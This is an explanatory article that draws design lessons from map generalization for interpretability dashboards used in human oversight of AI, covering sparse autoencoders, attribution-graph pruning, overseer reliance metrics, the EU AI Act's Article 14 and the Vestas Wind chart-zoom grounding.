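# Design lessons from cartography for interpretability dashboards used in human oversight

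## What interpretability dashboards show and what mapmakers study

An interpretability dashboard displays measurements of an artificial intelligence (AI) model's internal workings, or estimates of what drove its output. Researchers are its usual readers, but it could also serve an overseer, a person who must decide whether to accept, correct or stop what an AI system does. There are more measurements than anyone can inspect, so the designer has to leave most of them out, group some of the rest and choose marks to represent them. Cartographers do comparable work when they turn survey data into a map, and they have studied it seriously since the first half of the twentieth century.

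In its simplest form, human oversight is one person making one decision. Suppose a magazine editor runs a submission through an AI-text detector, which labels it "AI". She can reject the piece, overrule the detector or stop using it. The label alone gives her little basis for choosing, because correct and mistaken labels look the same on the screen. A display of what led the detector to its label might help her tell them apart.

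### Activations, features and the displays made from them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. For the token "Dallas", each layer of a mid-sized model produces a few thousand activations. People can rarely interpret these numbers by reading them directly. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, explain that a single neuron often performs many seemingly unrelated functions, perhaps because models represent more concepts than they have neurons.

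Researchers therefore look for features, patterns of activity that an analysis method treats as one unit. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a paper on diagnosing faulty feature descriptions, gives two examples. A feature that activates on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" captures mathematics, and one that activates on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" captures typing errors.

The most widely adopted tool for extracting features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that rewrites a model's activations as a short list of active features. An encoder first turns the activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths:

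f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here W_enc and b_enc are numbers that the SAE acquires in training, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the original activations from that list:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

SAE training balances two conflicting goals, keeping the rebuilt x̂ close to x and keeping few features active. Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR) explains that a sparsity penalty encourages the second. According to Kim and colleagues, fewer than 1% of features are typically active for any one input. SAEs usually have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, so even in a small one an input may activate more than a hundred. The features don't come with labels. A person, or more often another language model, writes a label for each feature after reading passages on which it is active, and the label may be wrong.

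A heatmap, or saliency map, colours each pixel or word of the input according to an attribution method's estimate of how much it contributed to the output. If an image classifier labels a photograph "wolf", the strongest colour may fall on the animal's face or on the snow behind it, and snow would be a reason to distrust the label. Krug, Ratul and colleagues (2022), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps*, point out that a heatmap explains only one example, and that some methods mislead because their relevance scores depend too weakly on the output.

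An attribution graph shows estimated steps between a model's input and output. Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In their graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", which combine with features for "capital" to make the output "Austin" more likely. The graph also shows a shortcut that bypasses the intermediate step. The researchers grouped related features by hand into what they call supernodes, such as "say a capital", to make the diagram readable.

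The arrows in such a graph have an exact meaning, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out. They first train a substitute for part of the model, with readable features in place of neurons. The weight of an arrow from feature s to feature t is then

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the strength of s on this prompt and w(s→t) is the connection between the two in the substitute model. A feature with strength 4 and a connection of 0.5 adds 2 to its target, and all the arrows into a feature add up to the input that determines whether it activates. Where the substitute fails to reproduce the original, the graph contains "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. Even after pruning, the removal of parts with little influence on the output, hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about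 a quarter of the prompts they tried, so their published diagrams are a selection of successes.

### A feature page on Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia, an open-source platform for exploring model internals, lets visitors search more than 50 million features and similar units, many of which have their own page. One example is feature 20156 in layer 9 of Gemma-2-9B-IT, a language model from Google DeepMind. The feature concerns dashboards, and its page has most of the usual panels.

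The explanations at the top are short labels written by language models. GPT-4o mini produced "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code", while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced "dashboard". These labels differ in scope, so a reader who saw only one would get a different idea of the feature. Two further panels list logits, the scores from which a model picks its next token. The positive list contains the tokens that the feature promotes most, headed by "Dashboard" at 2.17. Its scores are large, and nearly all its tokens are spellings of one word. The negative list contains tokens that the feature suppresses, including "wine" at −0.32 and "bite" at −0.28. These scores are small and the tokens have no obvious theme, so a reader can probably learn little from them.

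Activation density is the share of tokens on which the feature is active at all, here 0.003%. The page cites a sample of 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens, and 0.003% of that is roughly a hundred tokens.

Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, an undated guide to these pages, describes the other main panels. One shows top activations, the passages that activate the feature most strongly. In a test box, visitors can enter their own text and see how the feature responds. Some explanations have a score of up to 100, also assigned by a language model. Visitors can vote on explanations, add their own and leave comments. The guide says the page "can seem a little overwhelming at first".

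*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents a screen closer to what the editor with the suspicious submission needs. She would paste in the text and get the prediction, followed by cards for the features that pushed it most strongly towards "AI" and towards "human". Each card gives a machine-written description of the feature with a quality score for that description, the feature's net contribution to the prediction, and how often it occurred in AI and human training texts. Coloured highlights mark the tokens on which each feature is active, and hovering over a card hides the other features' highlights. The highlights look like a heatmap, but they don't show a feature's contribution to the prediction, which is given on the card.

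### How mapmakers reduce detail

Fairbairn, Gartner and Peterson (2025), in *Experiencing mapping and maps*, define a map as a perceivable, designed interface that "represents and communicates spatial entities and relations". Maps need designing partly because some features are too small to draw to scale. A building 20 metres wide takes up 2 millimetres on a map at 1:10,000 but only 0.02 millimetres at 1:1,000,000, which is too small to print or see. The mapmaker has to decide whether to show the building and, if so, how.

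Cartographers call these decisions map generalization, which covers all the changes that turn detailed map data into a less detailed map. The Swiss cartographer Eduard Imhof published a study of city plans at different scales in 1937 and listed the changes he found. From the 1970s to the 1990s, generalization was probably the most thoroughly studied part of cartography, largely because computers made automating it seem possible. In 1988, Robert McMaster and Stuart Shea divided the process into three sets of decisions. The mapmaker decides why the map needs generalizing and how to judge success, then examines which parts of the map need it, and then chooses which operations to apply.

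Those operations are called operators. Researchers have published more than a dozen lists of them, and the lists differ considerably. Eight common operators have rough counterparts on a dashboard.

| Operator | What a mapmaker does | Comparable dashboard operation |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Leaves whole items off, as when a world map shows 50 cities out of millions | Showing only the most influential features, or pruning an attribution graph |
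| Simplification | Removes points that add little to the shape of a line, such as a river's small bends | Cutting a long example passage to the words around the feature's peak |
| Merging | Joins neighbours into one item of the same kind: separate ridges become one mountain chain | Treating near-duplicate features as one feature |
| Aggregation | Combines items into a new kind of thing: buildings become an urban area | Grouping features into one node, such as "say a capital" |
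| Typification | Replaces many similar items with a few representative symbols: dozens of mines become three or four | Showing a handful of passages to stand for thousands of activations |
| Classification | Reduces many values to a few categories: 120 types of land cover become five | Sorting features into diagnostic types, as Kim and colleagues do |
| Exaggeration | Draws something larger than scale allows, such as hairpin bends on a mountain road | Thickening a thin arrow so that a weak influence stays visible |
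| Displacement | Moves symbols apart when they would overlap, as with Brazzaville and Kinshasa on either bank of the Congo | Spreading out nodes or points that cover one another |

In a broader sense, simplification also includes merging, aggregation and classification, since all of them reduce the detail of the features the mapmaker has selected. The operators interact. For example, an exaggerated road may cover the railway beside it, and the mapmaker then has to move the railway.

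Merging and aggregation are easy to confuse on a dashboard, but they let a reader infer different things. Two merged ridges are still mountains, so anything true of mountains should hold for the chain. Aggregation creates a new kind of object, as when buildings are grouped into an urban area. A supernode is likewise a category that a researcher made up for one diagram, not a feature extracted by an SAE or a similar method. Typification fits less well than the table suggests. A cartographer's three mine symbols stand for ordinary mines, whereas a panel of top activations shows the most extreme cases, which may not be much like the ordinary ones.

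Symbolization is the choice of colour, size, shape or position to represent a quantity or category. Cartographers tend to consider it together with generalization, because the two determine how crowded a map looks. A map can hold a great deal and still seem clear at first glance if its less important layers are pale, but the same content looks cluttered when every layer is equally strong. On the text detector's screen, choosing which feature cards to show is selection, and choosing the colour of the highlights is symbolization. A designer who finds the screen too busy could show fewer cards, which removes information, or make the highlights paler, which does not.

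### Where the comparison is weak

A surveyor who doubts a mapped coastline can check it against a satellite image or another team's survey made with different instruments. The measurements still depend partly on the method, because the measured length of a coast grows as the survey gets finer, but the land and the sea exist regardless of how they are measured.

Features have no such second source. Kim and colleagues stress that they lack ground-truth explanations, and Lindsey and colleagues write that their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy". Researchers also decide in advance how many features to extract, as if a cartographer fixed the number of towns in a country before surveying it. For Claude 3.5 Haiku alone, Ameisen and colleagues trained substitutes with 300,000 to 30 million features.

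In a joint review by researchers from five organizations, Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen discuss how language models add numbers. Earlier work had found evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task instead contain "lookup table" features, each tied to particular combinations of inputs. The training of the substitute model behind these graphs preserves information but not geometry, so it can "shatter" a smooth structure into pieces. Two careful methods thus give different pictures of the same computation, and a dashboard that displays the lookup table features does not show its reader the helix.

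Researchers can alter a model's activations and watch the output, whereas mapmakers cannot run such experiments on land. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Such experiments test whether a group of features has the effect that the graph predicts. They do not settle whether the group has the right boundaries, which is what a second survey would check for a coastline.

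Someone who walks down a street missing from a map learns that the map is incomplete. An overseer can't check a dashboard this way, and may know the model only through the display. An attribution graph also covers a single prompt, while a road map serves for many journeys. For example, a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 without showing how it adds in general.

For these reasons, a lesson from cartography is only a hypothesis about dashboards until somebody tests it on them. No published experiment appears to have measured whether a rule of map design improves an overseer's decisions with a display of model internals. Some lessons should transfer better than others. A finding about how the eye responds to colour probably holds for any screen, because it concerns human vision. A designer has much less reason to trust a rule about which towns to keep on a map when choosing which model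 features to show, because that rule rests on facts about towns.

### Earlier map-inspired tools

Designers of AI explanations have used map-like ideas before, mostly without drawing on cartographers' research. Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) built *SUMMIT* to show what an image classifier had learned about a whole class of images. It counts which neurons are most active across all the pictures in the class and which earlier neurons influence those most, then keeps the top ones as a graph. They called this an attribution graph, six years before Anthropic's researchers used the term for single prompts. For pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, the graph showed that the classifier relied partly on a feature for hands holding fish. A second view places each of the 1,000 classes as a point on a plane, with similar classes close together.

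*NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021), by an overlapping team, added aggregation by grouping neurons that respond to the same concept, such as "dog face". To test the groups, 244 online workers looked at image patches for six neurons at a time and chose which, if any, belonged together. Workers wrongly included an unrelated neuron 11.8% of the time with the system's groups and 6.1% of the time with groups that the researchers had picked by hand. In sets with no underlying group, the false-positive rate was 30.6%. People readily see a pattern in a random assortment, so a group that looks convincing on a dashboard is weak evidence that the model contains it.

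Krug and colleagues based their display on the coloured maps of the head that neuroscientists use to show electrical activity in the brain. They placed a network's similar neurons near each other and coloured the space between them. Some layouts left gaps, which the colouring filled in. In one picture, this enlarged a red region so much that highly active neurons wrongly appeared to be the majority. To correct this, the researchers spread the neurons evenly, a form of displacement.

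Only Gupta and Loukissas (2023), in *Making Smart Cities Explainable*, argue from the history of maps. Their example is John Snow's map of the 1854 cholera outbreak in London, which plotted deaths alongside water pumps and showed them clustering around the pump in Broad Street. They credit the map with being easy to read, showing how it was made, drawing on local knowledge and making clear how it represented the city. That clarity later allowed the design critic Edward Tufte to object that dots for deaths don't show how many people lived in each place. Gupta and Loukissas want explanations of the algorithms that shape cities to invite the same kind of objection. They did not test the proposal on readers, and it concerns algorithms whose data are already tied to physical locations.

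## Defining the decision the display has to support

A road map and a geological map of the same valley may both be accurate, but only the road map helps a driver find the next junction. Cartographers therefore judge a map by its purpose as well as its accuracy. Hegarty (2011), in *The Cognitive Science of Visual-Spatial Displays*, reviewed experiments on maps, graphs and diagrams and concluded that the best display depends on the task. She quotes the psychologist Lynn Liben on maps: "it is not only of something, it is for something".

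Even for simple charts, the best display depends on the question. People read exact values better from a table and notice trends better on a graph. When researchers tested bar charts against pie charts, bar charts were slightly better for comparing two amounts, such as the populations of Europe and Africa. Pie charts were more efficient for comparing combinations of amounts, even though statisticians had preferred bar charts for much of the twentieth century.

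The textbook chapter *Map Design* (2010) counts planning as part of design, so a mapmaker's work starts with deciding what information to include, before drawing anything. The equivalent step for a dashboard designer is to write down which decision the overseer has to make. "Understanding the model" is too vague a purpose because it doesn't rule out any measurement or give the designer a way to check whether the display works.

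### Four oversight tasks

In 1994 the cartographer Alan MacEachren proposed sorting maps by how people use them. *Communicating with Maps* (Scott, 2024) describes MacEachren's scheme as a cube with three axes. One runs from public to private audiences, another from presenting known facts to revealing unknown ones, and the last from low to high interaction. A printed map in a magazine lies near one corner, since it presents known facts to a wide audience that can't alter it. A tool that epidemiologists use to explore their data lies near the opposite corner.

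Dashboards for overseers usually have a small audience, so the other two axes distinguish them better. Those axes help separate four tasks: approving one output, monitoring a stream of outputs, auditing a model for a hidden fault, and exploring without a hypothesis.

The magazine editor with a suspicious submission has one output to approve or reject, and she needs to judge whether the evidence behind the detector's label is good. If the top card on her screen reads "numbered headings" and her magazine asks contributors to use them, she has a reason to overrule the label. She needs only a few cards for this and has little use for zooming, filtering or the thousands of inactive features. Her display resembles the magazine map because it presents existing measurements that she only has to read.

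Monitoring is a different task, because a supervisor can't read the cards for every submission if a publisher runs 5,000 a week through the detector. She has to notice when something changes, for example when a newly released language model writes prose that the detector mistakes for human. Her display should therefore show the normal range and any departure from it. Hegarty gives the example of a power plant where the fluid in four reservoirs must stay equal. If the four gauges aren't aligned, the operator has to compare their readings, but four aligned bars make an unequal level visible at once. The supervisor's screen could similarly show this week's share of "AI" labels next to the usual share.

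People may miss changes even on a clear display. *Naive Realism* (Smallman and St. John, 2005) describes studies for the United States Navy in which people actively monitoring a busy display sometimes detected changes at close to chance. A table that automatically listed the important changes improved response times by as much as 80% and cut misses to zero. A monitoring dashboard would probably benefit from a similar list, showing which features became more or less frequent and when.

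An auditor looks for a fault that ordinary use has not revealed. She might suspect that the detector mislabels people who write in a second language. No single submission can settle this, so she needs to compare many texts by first- and second-language writers, with the error rate and the active features for each group. Rare features matter because a fault that affects one text in a thousand will hardly change an average and may never appear in a list of top features. She also needs more interaction than the editor does, such as the ability to suppress a suspect feature and rerun the detector. The answer is unknown when she starts, but it is definite, since the detector either has the suspected fault or doesn't.

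A researcher who explores without a hypothesis, such as someone browsing Neuronpedia to see what turns up, has no such answer to aim at. Exploration calls for a broad overview, a quick way to move from it to single examples, and as few prior decisions as possible about what is interesting, because researchers can't discover what the designer has removed. It produces a hypothesis, which someone then has to test. Map research offers less help with exploration than with the other tasks. Hegarty notes that cognitive scientists have mostly studied well-defined tasks on fairly simple displays, and have done much less on open-ended work with thousands of data points.

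Attribution graphs and Neuronpedia's feature pages suit exploration better than approval. A large graph lets a researcher follow unexpected paths, but the editor would have to find the few relevant nodes herself. An organization that needs to do both tasks could build two screens. Hegarty says that people who monitor complex systems such as power plants may need several displays, and that designers should keep the elements consistent across them. On a dashboard, a feature would have the same name and colour on the approval and audit screens.

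### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will make some of this work a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the law as amended up to July 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, override an output and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, "the interpretation tools and methods available", and to remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on the system's output.

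These duties match approving and monitoring more closely than auditing or exploring, since they concern the period of use. They don't require a display of model internals, and the article mentions interpretation tools only as an example. It gives no test for correct interpretation. Its clause on automation bias covers only awareness, and an overseer who is aware of the bias can still accept a wrong output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

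Article 14 does not apply yet. In 2026 the European Union amended the Act, postponing the article's application but leaving its wording unchanged. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The Act generally covers a system already on the market by the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

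Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only the quality management standard for high-risk systems and were still developing the rest. Designers therefore have no official EU standard for showing that a display makes oversight effective, so they have to choose their own measures.

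### Measuring reliance

When an overseer approves outputs one at a time, two rates describe her decisions. Agreement with correct outputs is the share of the AI's correct outputs that she accepts. The error recovery rate is the share of its wrong outputs that she rejects and replaces with the right answer. If p is the share of outputs that the AI gets right, the accuracy of her final decisions is

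accuracy = p × agreement + (1 − p) × recovery

Suppose the detector labels 200 submissions and gets 180 right, so p is 0.9. The table uses invented numbers to compare three ways the editor might respond.

| Editor's behaviour | Correct labels accepted (of 180) | Wrong labels corrected (of 20) | Right decisions (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every label | 180 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 180 (90%) |
| Sees the label only | 171 (95%) | 4 (20%) | 175 (87.5%) |
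| Sees the label and feature cards | 162 (90%) | 14 (70%) | 176 (88%) |

Accepting every label gives the highest accuracy, so by that measure the editor is pointless. The feature cards raise the share of wrong labels she corrects from 20% to 70%, but accuracy rises by only half a percentage point because she also overrules nine more correct labels. Compared with accepting everything, she corrects 14 errors and introduces 18. Her review is therefore worthwhile only if leaving a wrong label in place does at least 1.3 times as much harm as overruling a correct one (18 ÷ 14). An evaluation should report how often she corrects wrong labels and how often she overrules correct ones, because accuracy alone hides this trade-off.

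Overreliance means accepting a wrong output when one could have rejected it. With two possible labels, rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one, so the share of wrong labels accepted and the error recovery rate add up to 100%. With more options, the total may be less than 100%. For example, a doctor who replaces an AI's wrong diagnosis with another wrong diagnosis has avoided overreliance but hasn't recovered from the error.

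Trust is a separate, subjective measure, usually taken from a questionnaire, and it can rise for reasons unrelated to the AI's accuracy. *Decision making with visualizations*, a cross-disciplinary review, describes an experiment in which people rated articles with three-dimensional brain images as more scientific than articles with flat images or diagrams. An impressive dashboard might have the same effect on an overseer. A high trust score therefore doesn't show that she accepts the right outputs and rejects the wrong ones.

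The other tasks need different scores. For monitoring, the obvious ones are the share of real changes the overseer notices, how quickly she notices them and how many false alarms she raises. Auditing can be scored by whether the auditor finds the fault and whether she reports faults that don't exist. Exploration is the hardest to score, and the best available measure may be how many of the resulting hypotheses survive a later test.

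### What people prefer and what helps them

Experiments with maps suggest that asking overseers which display they like would be a poor substitute for measuring any of this, though it would be easier. Smallman and St. John blame "naive realism", their term for a misplaced faith in people's ability to extract information from realistic displays. People expect a lifelike picture to be easy to read because seeing feels effortless, accurate and complete, but the eye samples only a little of a scene and the brain fills in the rest.

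In the Navy studies, people identified abstract military symbols better than miniature three-dimensional ships and aircraft in tests of naming, memory and visual search, even though users liked the miniatures and expected them to help. Many real aircraft look alike, so lifelike icons of them do too, but a designer can make symbols as distinct as necessary. The researchers also tested a high-speed replay of recent events. Participants did worse with it than with no tool because they missed new changes while watching old ones, although many participants and professional colleagues had expected it to be useful.

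Experts might be expected to choose better displays, but a 2009 study by Mary Hegarty, Harvey Smallman and two co-authors asked meteorologists about their preferences without examining their performance, as Chong notes in *Evaluating the Effect of Display Realism on Natural Resource Decision Making*. *Choosing and Using Geospatial Displays* (Hegarty, Smallman and Stull, 2012) examined both preferences and performance. In its first experiment, undergraduates answered questions using weather maps with varying numbers of irrelevant variables and judged which maps would work best. The irrelevant variables slowed them down and increased their errors, yet they favoured the more complex, realistic-looking maps about a third of the time. A second experiment tracked students' eyes and found that these maps led them to look more often at both the relevant and the irrelevant regions.

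The third experiment compared students with experienced meteorologists. The meteorologists were as likely as the students to prefer realistic maps, and more likely to choose extra weather variables that the task did not require. They were also slower and less accurate with complex maps, so their expertise in weather evidently did not make them good judges of weather maps. Still, the students favoured the complex maps in only a minority of cases, so the results support the claim that preference is unreliable, but not the stronger claim that people usually choose the wrong display.

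Chong looked for the same effect with interactive maps. Forty students at the University of Arizona acted as land managers and ranked sites by vegetation, roads, slope and rainfall. Half were graduate students with experience in resource management, and the rest were undergraduates with none. Each used a plain two-dimensional map and a realistic three-dimensional one with aerial photographs draped over the terrain. The task did not require the added realism. Software errors spoiled two students' results. The other 38 took an average of 701 seconds with the plain map and 834 seconds with the realistic one, or 19% longer. Average accuracy was 92% with the plain map and 96% with the realistic one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

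Realism thus slowed these students down without making them less accurate. Most of them knew it, since 29 of the 38 believed they had been faster with the plain map, and seven of the other nine were wrong about their speed. Chong also concludes that many misjudged their accuracy, but his evidence is weak. He writes that 13 of the 16 people who thought they were more accurate in 3D had in fact done better in 2D, and later that eight of the people who liked the 3D map best had scored equally on both. Many of the experienced students reduced the problem by tilting the 3D map until they looked straight down on it, which more or less turned it into the plain one.

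This suggests letting overseers adjust the dashboard themselves, but adjustment has drawbacks too. Hegarty cites an experiment in which deciding to remove irrelevant variables from a display took more time and attention than working with the clutter. In another, people were better at imagining a cross-section of an object if they rotated a computer model to face the cut, but many never rotated it that way. A designer who knows what the task requires should therefore make the focused display the default.

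Hegarty qualifies the case for simple maps in the Association for Psychological Science's *For Map Users, Less May Be More*. She says extra variables may slow forecasters' judgement about one variable but give them a deeper understanding that helps them anticipate tomorrow's weather. The experiments scored answers to narrow questions, so they could not have detected this benefit. This is a reason for a dashboard to give the editor a short list of cards and the auditor much more.

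The evidence from maps carries over to dashboards only in part. Activations have no natural appearance, so a dashboard can't be lifelike in the way a terrain map can. An overseer who asks to see the whole attribution graph may be a closer parallel to the meteorologists who wanted additional variables. But the map researchers knew which variables were irrelevant because they had set the task, while a dashboard designer often doesn't know which features are irrelevant to an overseer's decision. Smallman and St. John acknowledge that users may want realism partly to guard against designers who remove something they need, and an overseer has more reason to worry about this than someone reading a weather map.

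## Choosing what to leave out

Once designers know which decision a dashboard has to support, they can start on selection, the choice of which items to show. Cartographers divide selection into deciding how many items a map can hold and which ones to keep.

### Ranking towns

In 1966 Friedrich Töpfer and Wolfgang Pillewizer published a formula for the number of items, which cartographers call the radical law after its square root:

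n_new = n_old × √(M_old / M_new)

Here n_old is the number of items on the original map, n_new is the number to keep on the smaller-scale map, and M is the second number in each map's scale, such as 50,000 for 1:50,000. Suppose a map at 1:50,000 shows 400 villages and a cartographer redraws it at 1:200,000. The square root of 50,000 ÷ 200,000 is 0.5, so she keeps 200 villages. The same land now takes up a sixteenth as much paper, so the remaining villages are eight times as crowded and need smaller symbols.

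The formula summarises what mapmakers had done on existing maps. There is no reason to expect the same square root to suit model features, and a dashboard has no map scale to put into it. The formula also doesn't determine which 200 villages to keep.

Choosing which cities to show on a map by population alone tends to crowd some regions and empty others. In the 2020 census, six of the ten most populous cities in the United States were in California or Texas, and none was in the north-west. Cartographers therefore often rank cities by local importance, for example by combining a city's population with its distance from the nearest much larger one. Billings, Montana, has fewer than 120,000 people but is included under this method because it is hundreds of kilometres from any larger city.

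A formula that penalises closeness to a larger city can also fail by dropping Baltimore from a map and keeping Billings, which cartographers call the "Baltimore problem". Baltimore had about 586,000 people in 2020, roughly five times as many as Billings, but it is only about 60 kilometres from Washington, whose metropolitan area has more than twice as many people as Baltimore's. The makers of Natural Earth, a free set of world map data, ranked places by their own judgement instead.

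If the five strongest features behind an "AI" label all respond to formal connectives such as "moreover", the magazine editor sees the same reason five times in a list ranked by raw influence. Keeping only the strongest feature of each kind would make room for other reasons, but it could drop a strong feature because a stronger one resembles it. A dashboard designer has to decide what makes two features close, whereas a mapmaker can measure the distance from Baltimore to Washington. The text detector's separate cards for "AI" and "human" features are a simple version of local importance, because the best evidence against the label gets a card even when many features supporting the label are stronger.

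### Pruning an attribution graph

Attribution graphs need much heavier pruning, since even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues describe their pruning procedure in enough detail to follow step by step.

The paper's method starts with a table that has a row and a column for every node. Each entry is the weight of the arrow from the column's node to the row's node. The method removes the minus signs and scales each row to add up to 1, which turns the weights into shares of a node's total input. Without minus signs, a feature that pushes against the output can rank as highly as one that pushes for it. The paper also mentions a variant that sets negative weights to zero. A dashboard built on that variant could lose the evidence against an output before the ranking starts.

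The next step is to calculate indirect influence, because a feature can affect the output through other features as well as directly. Multiplying A by itself gives the strength of all the two-arrow paths, multiplying again gives the three-arrow paths, and so on. The total is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix, a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Take some invented shares for the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Suppose the output "Austin" gets 75% of its input from a "Texas" feature and 25% directly from a "Dallas" feature, and "Texas" gets 80% of its own input from "Dallas". The influence of "Dallas" on the output is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.85. That is more than the 0.75 of "Texas", although the direct arrow from "Dallas" is only a third as strong.

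If several output tokens are likely, a node's score is its average influence on them, weighted by their probabilities. The procedure divides each score by the total and adds up the results, starting with the highest. It keeps nodes as long as the running total stays at or below a threshold, 0.80 by default. A similar step then removes arrows, keeping those responsible for roughly 98% of the remaining influence.

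These settings typically keep about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the arrows, while reducing the amount of behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. Ameisen and colleagues also report how four thresholds affected the graph for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym. Completeness here is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that comes from features still in the graph.

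| Threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 removes more than three-quarters of the nodes and reduces completeness by 0.17. No threshold is clearly the right one. The researchers call their choice arbitrary and say they made it by hand, to preserve important paths while keeping the graph to a manageable size.

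The ranking itself has better support. Researchers switched off each feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Influence scores predicted the size of the change best, followed by the weight of the feature's direct arrow to the output, and then the strength of the feature's activation. A designer should therefore be wary of sorting features by activation strength, even though it is the easiest number to obtain.

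### When the fourth feature is the one that matters

A feature's influence on the output can differ from its relevance to an overseer's decision. Suppose the designer of the text detector's screen applies the 0.80 threshold to the five features behind an "AI" label (the numbers are invented).

| Feature | Influence | Running total | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal connectives | 0.40 | 0.40 | Yes |
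| Sentences of even length | 0.25 | 0.65 | Yes |
| Numbered headings | 0.15 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Phrasing typical of second-language writers | 0.12 | 0.92 | No |
| British spelling | 0.08 | 1.00 | No |

The editor sees three plausible reasons and accepts the label. Had she seen the fourth, she would have known that the detector may be penalising someone for writing in a second language, which might be her best reason to overrule it. Raising the threshold to 0.90 wouldn't bring the feature back, because including it takes the running total to 0.92. If the submission only just crossed the detector's cutoff, removing this feature could also have changed the label, despite its low rank.

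A simpler rule is to show a fixed number of top features. With three, the editor would see the same cards. The rules differ more when many features share the influence. If 50 features have 2% each, a top-five list covers only 10% of the influence, while the 0.80 threshold keeps 40 features, far more than the editor has time to read. A short list should therefore at least show how much of the influence it covers.

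On a short list, the 0.80 threshold can remove the most influential item. A single feature with 85% of the influence would take the running total past 0.80 immediately, so the published procedure would remove it and everything below it. This is unlikely in a graph with hundreds of nodes, but a designer who applies the rule to a handful of cards should keep the item that crosses the threshold.

Influence scores can also miss features that the model relied on. Attribution graphs take as given the model's attention, which moves information between tokens, so a feature that works by directing attention gets a low score. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. The graph for its answer, "B", consisted largely of features for text that follows that letter, and did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.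 On further investigation, they found three "correct answer" features that were crucial. An overseer judging whether the model recognized the correct answer or guessed would have needed to see these features.

### The grounding of Vestas Wind

A sailing accident shows how serious this kind of omission can be. On the evening of 29 November 2014, during a round-the-world race, the yacht Vestas Wind ran onto the Cargados Carajos Shoals, about 240 nautical miles north-east of Mauritius. Reuters reported that the crew abandoned the badly damaged boat in darkness and waded to a large rock. Coastguards rescued them at first light, it said. All nine survived, some with minor injuries.

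*Independent Report into the Stranding of Vestas Wind* (Oxenbould, Honey and Hawley, 2015), commissioned by the race organiser, found that the crew had been completely unaware of any danger nearby. Yet the shoals, a group of reefs and small islands, extend about 36 nautical miles from north to south and have appeared on charts since the seventeenth century. The Indian hydrographic office had surveyed them between 2008 and 2010. The most detailed level of the yacht's electronic chart apparently drew on that survey, but the crew would see the reef only if they zoomed in far enough.

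| Zoom level | Approximate scale | What the chart showed at the shoals |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1:3,300,000 | A blue area for depths of 200 metres or less, the name of the shoals and a few depths, the shallowest 20 metres; no reef or islands |
| B | 1:1,100,000 | The same, with an optional outline marking where a more detailed chart existed |
| C | 1:330,000 | Still no reef, except for a small piece at the southern tip |
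| D | Based on a chart at 1:75,000 | The reef and islands, clearly |

The night before this leg began, the organisers enlarged the racing area, which now included the shoals. The navigator looked at them on his laptop, which held only a basic world map, and noted a minimum depth of about 40 metres. During the race he zoomed in several times on a computer with the detailed charts, but never far enough to reach Level D. The skipper also checked on a computer without the detailed charts. The yacht needed less than 5 metres of water, so both men thought it could safely sail over the shoals. They had overlooked the 20-metre reading, though that would also have been deep enough.

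The depths printed across the area made the display more misleading than a blank would have been, because they suggested that someone had measured the area and found open water. Hydro International's *Charting Aspects of the Volvo Ocean Race Stranding* notes that in a video of the grounding, a crew member reports a depth of 40 metres just before the impact. The crew expected that depth, so even their last instrument reading did not reveal the mistake.

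Every paper chart that the inquiry examined showed the reef, including one at 1:45,000,000. Vestas Wind carried paper charts, but its navigator did not check them for dangers missing from the screen. Oxenbould and colleagues therefore blame both the crew's use of the electronic chart and the chart itself. Most of the other crews found the reef with the same software, usually because the outline or the blue colouring prompted them to zoom in. The Vestas Wind navigator also had the outline switched on, but it did not alert him.

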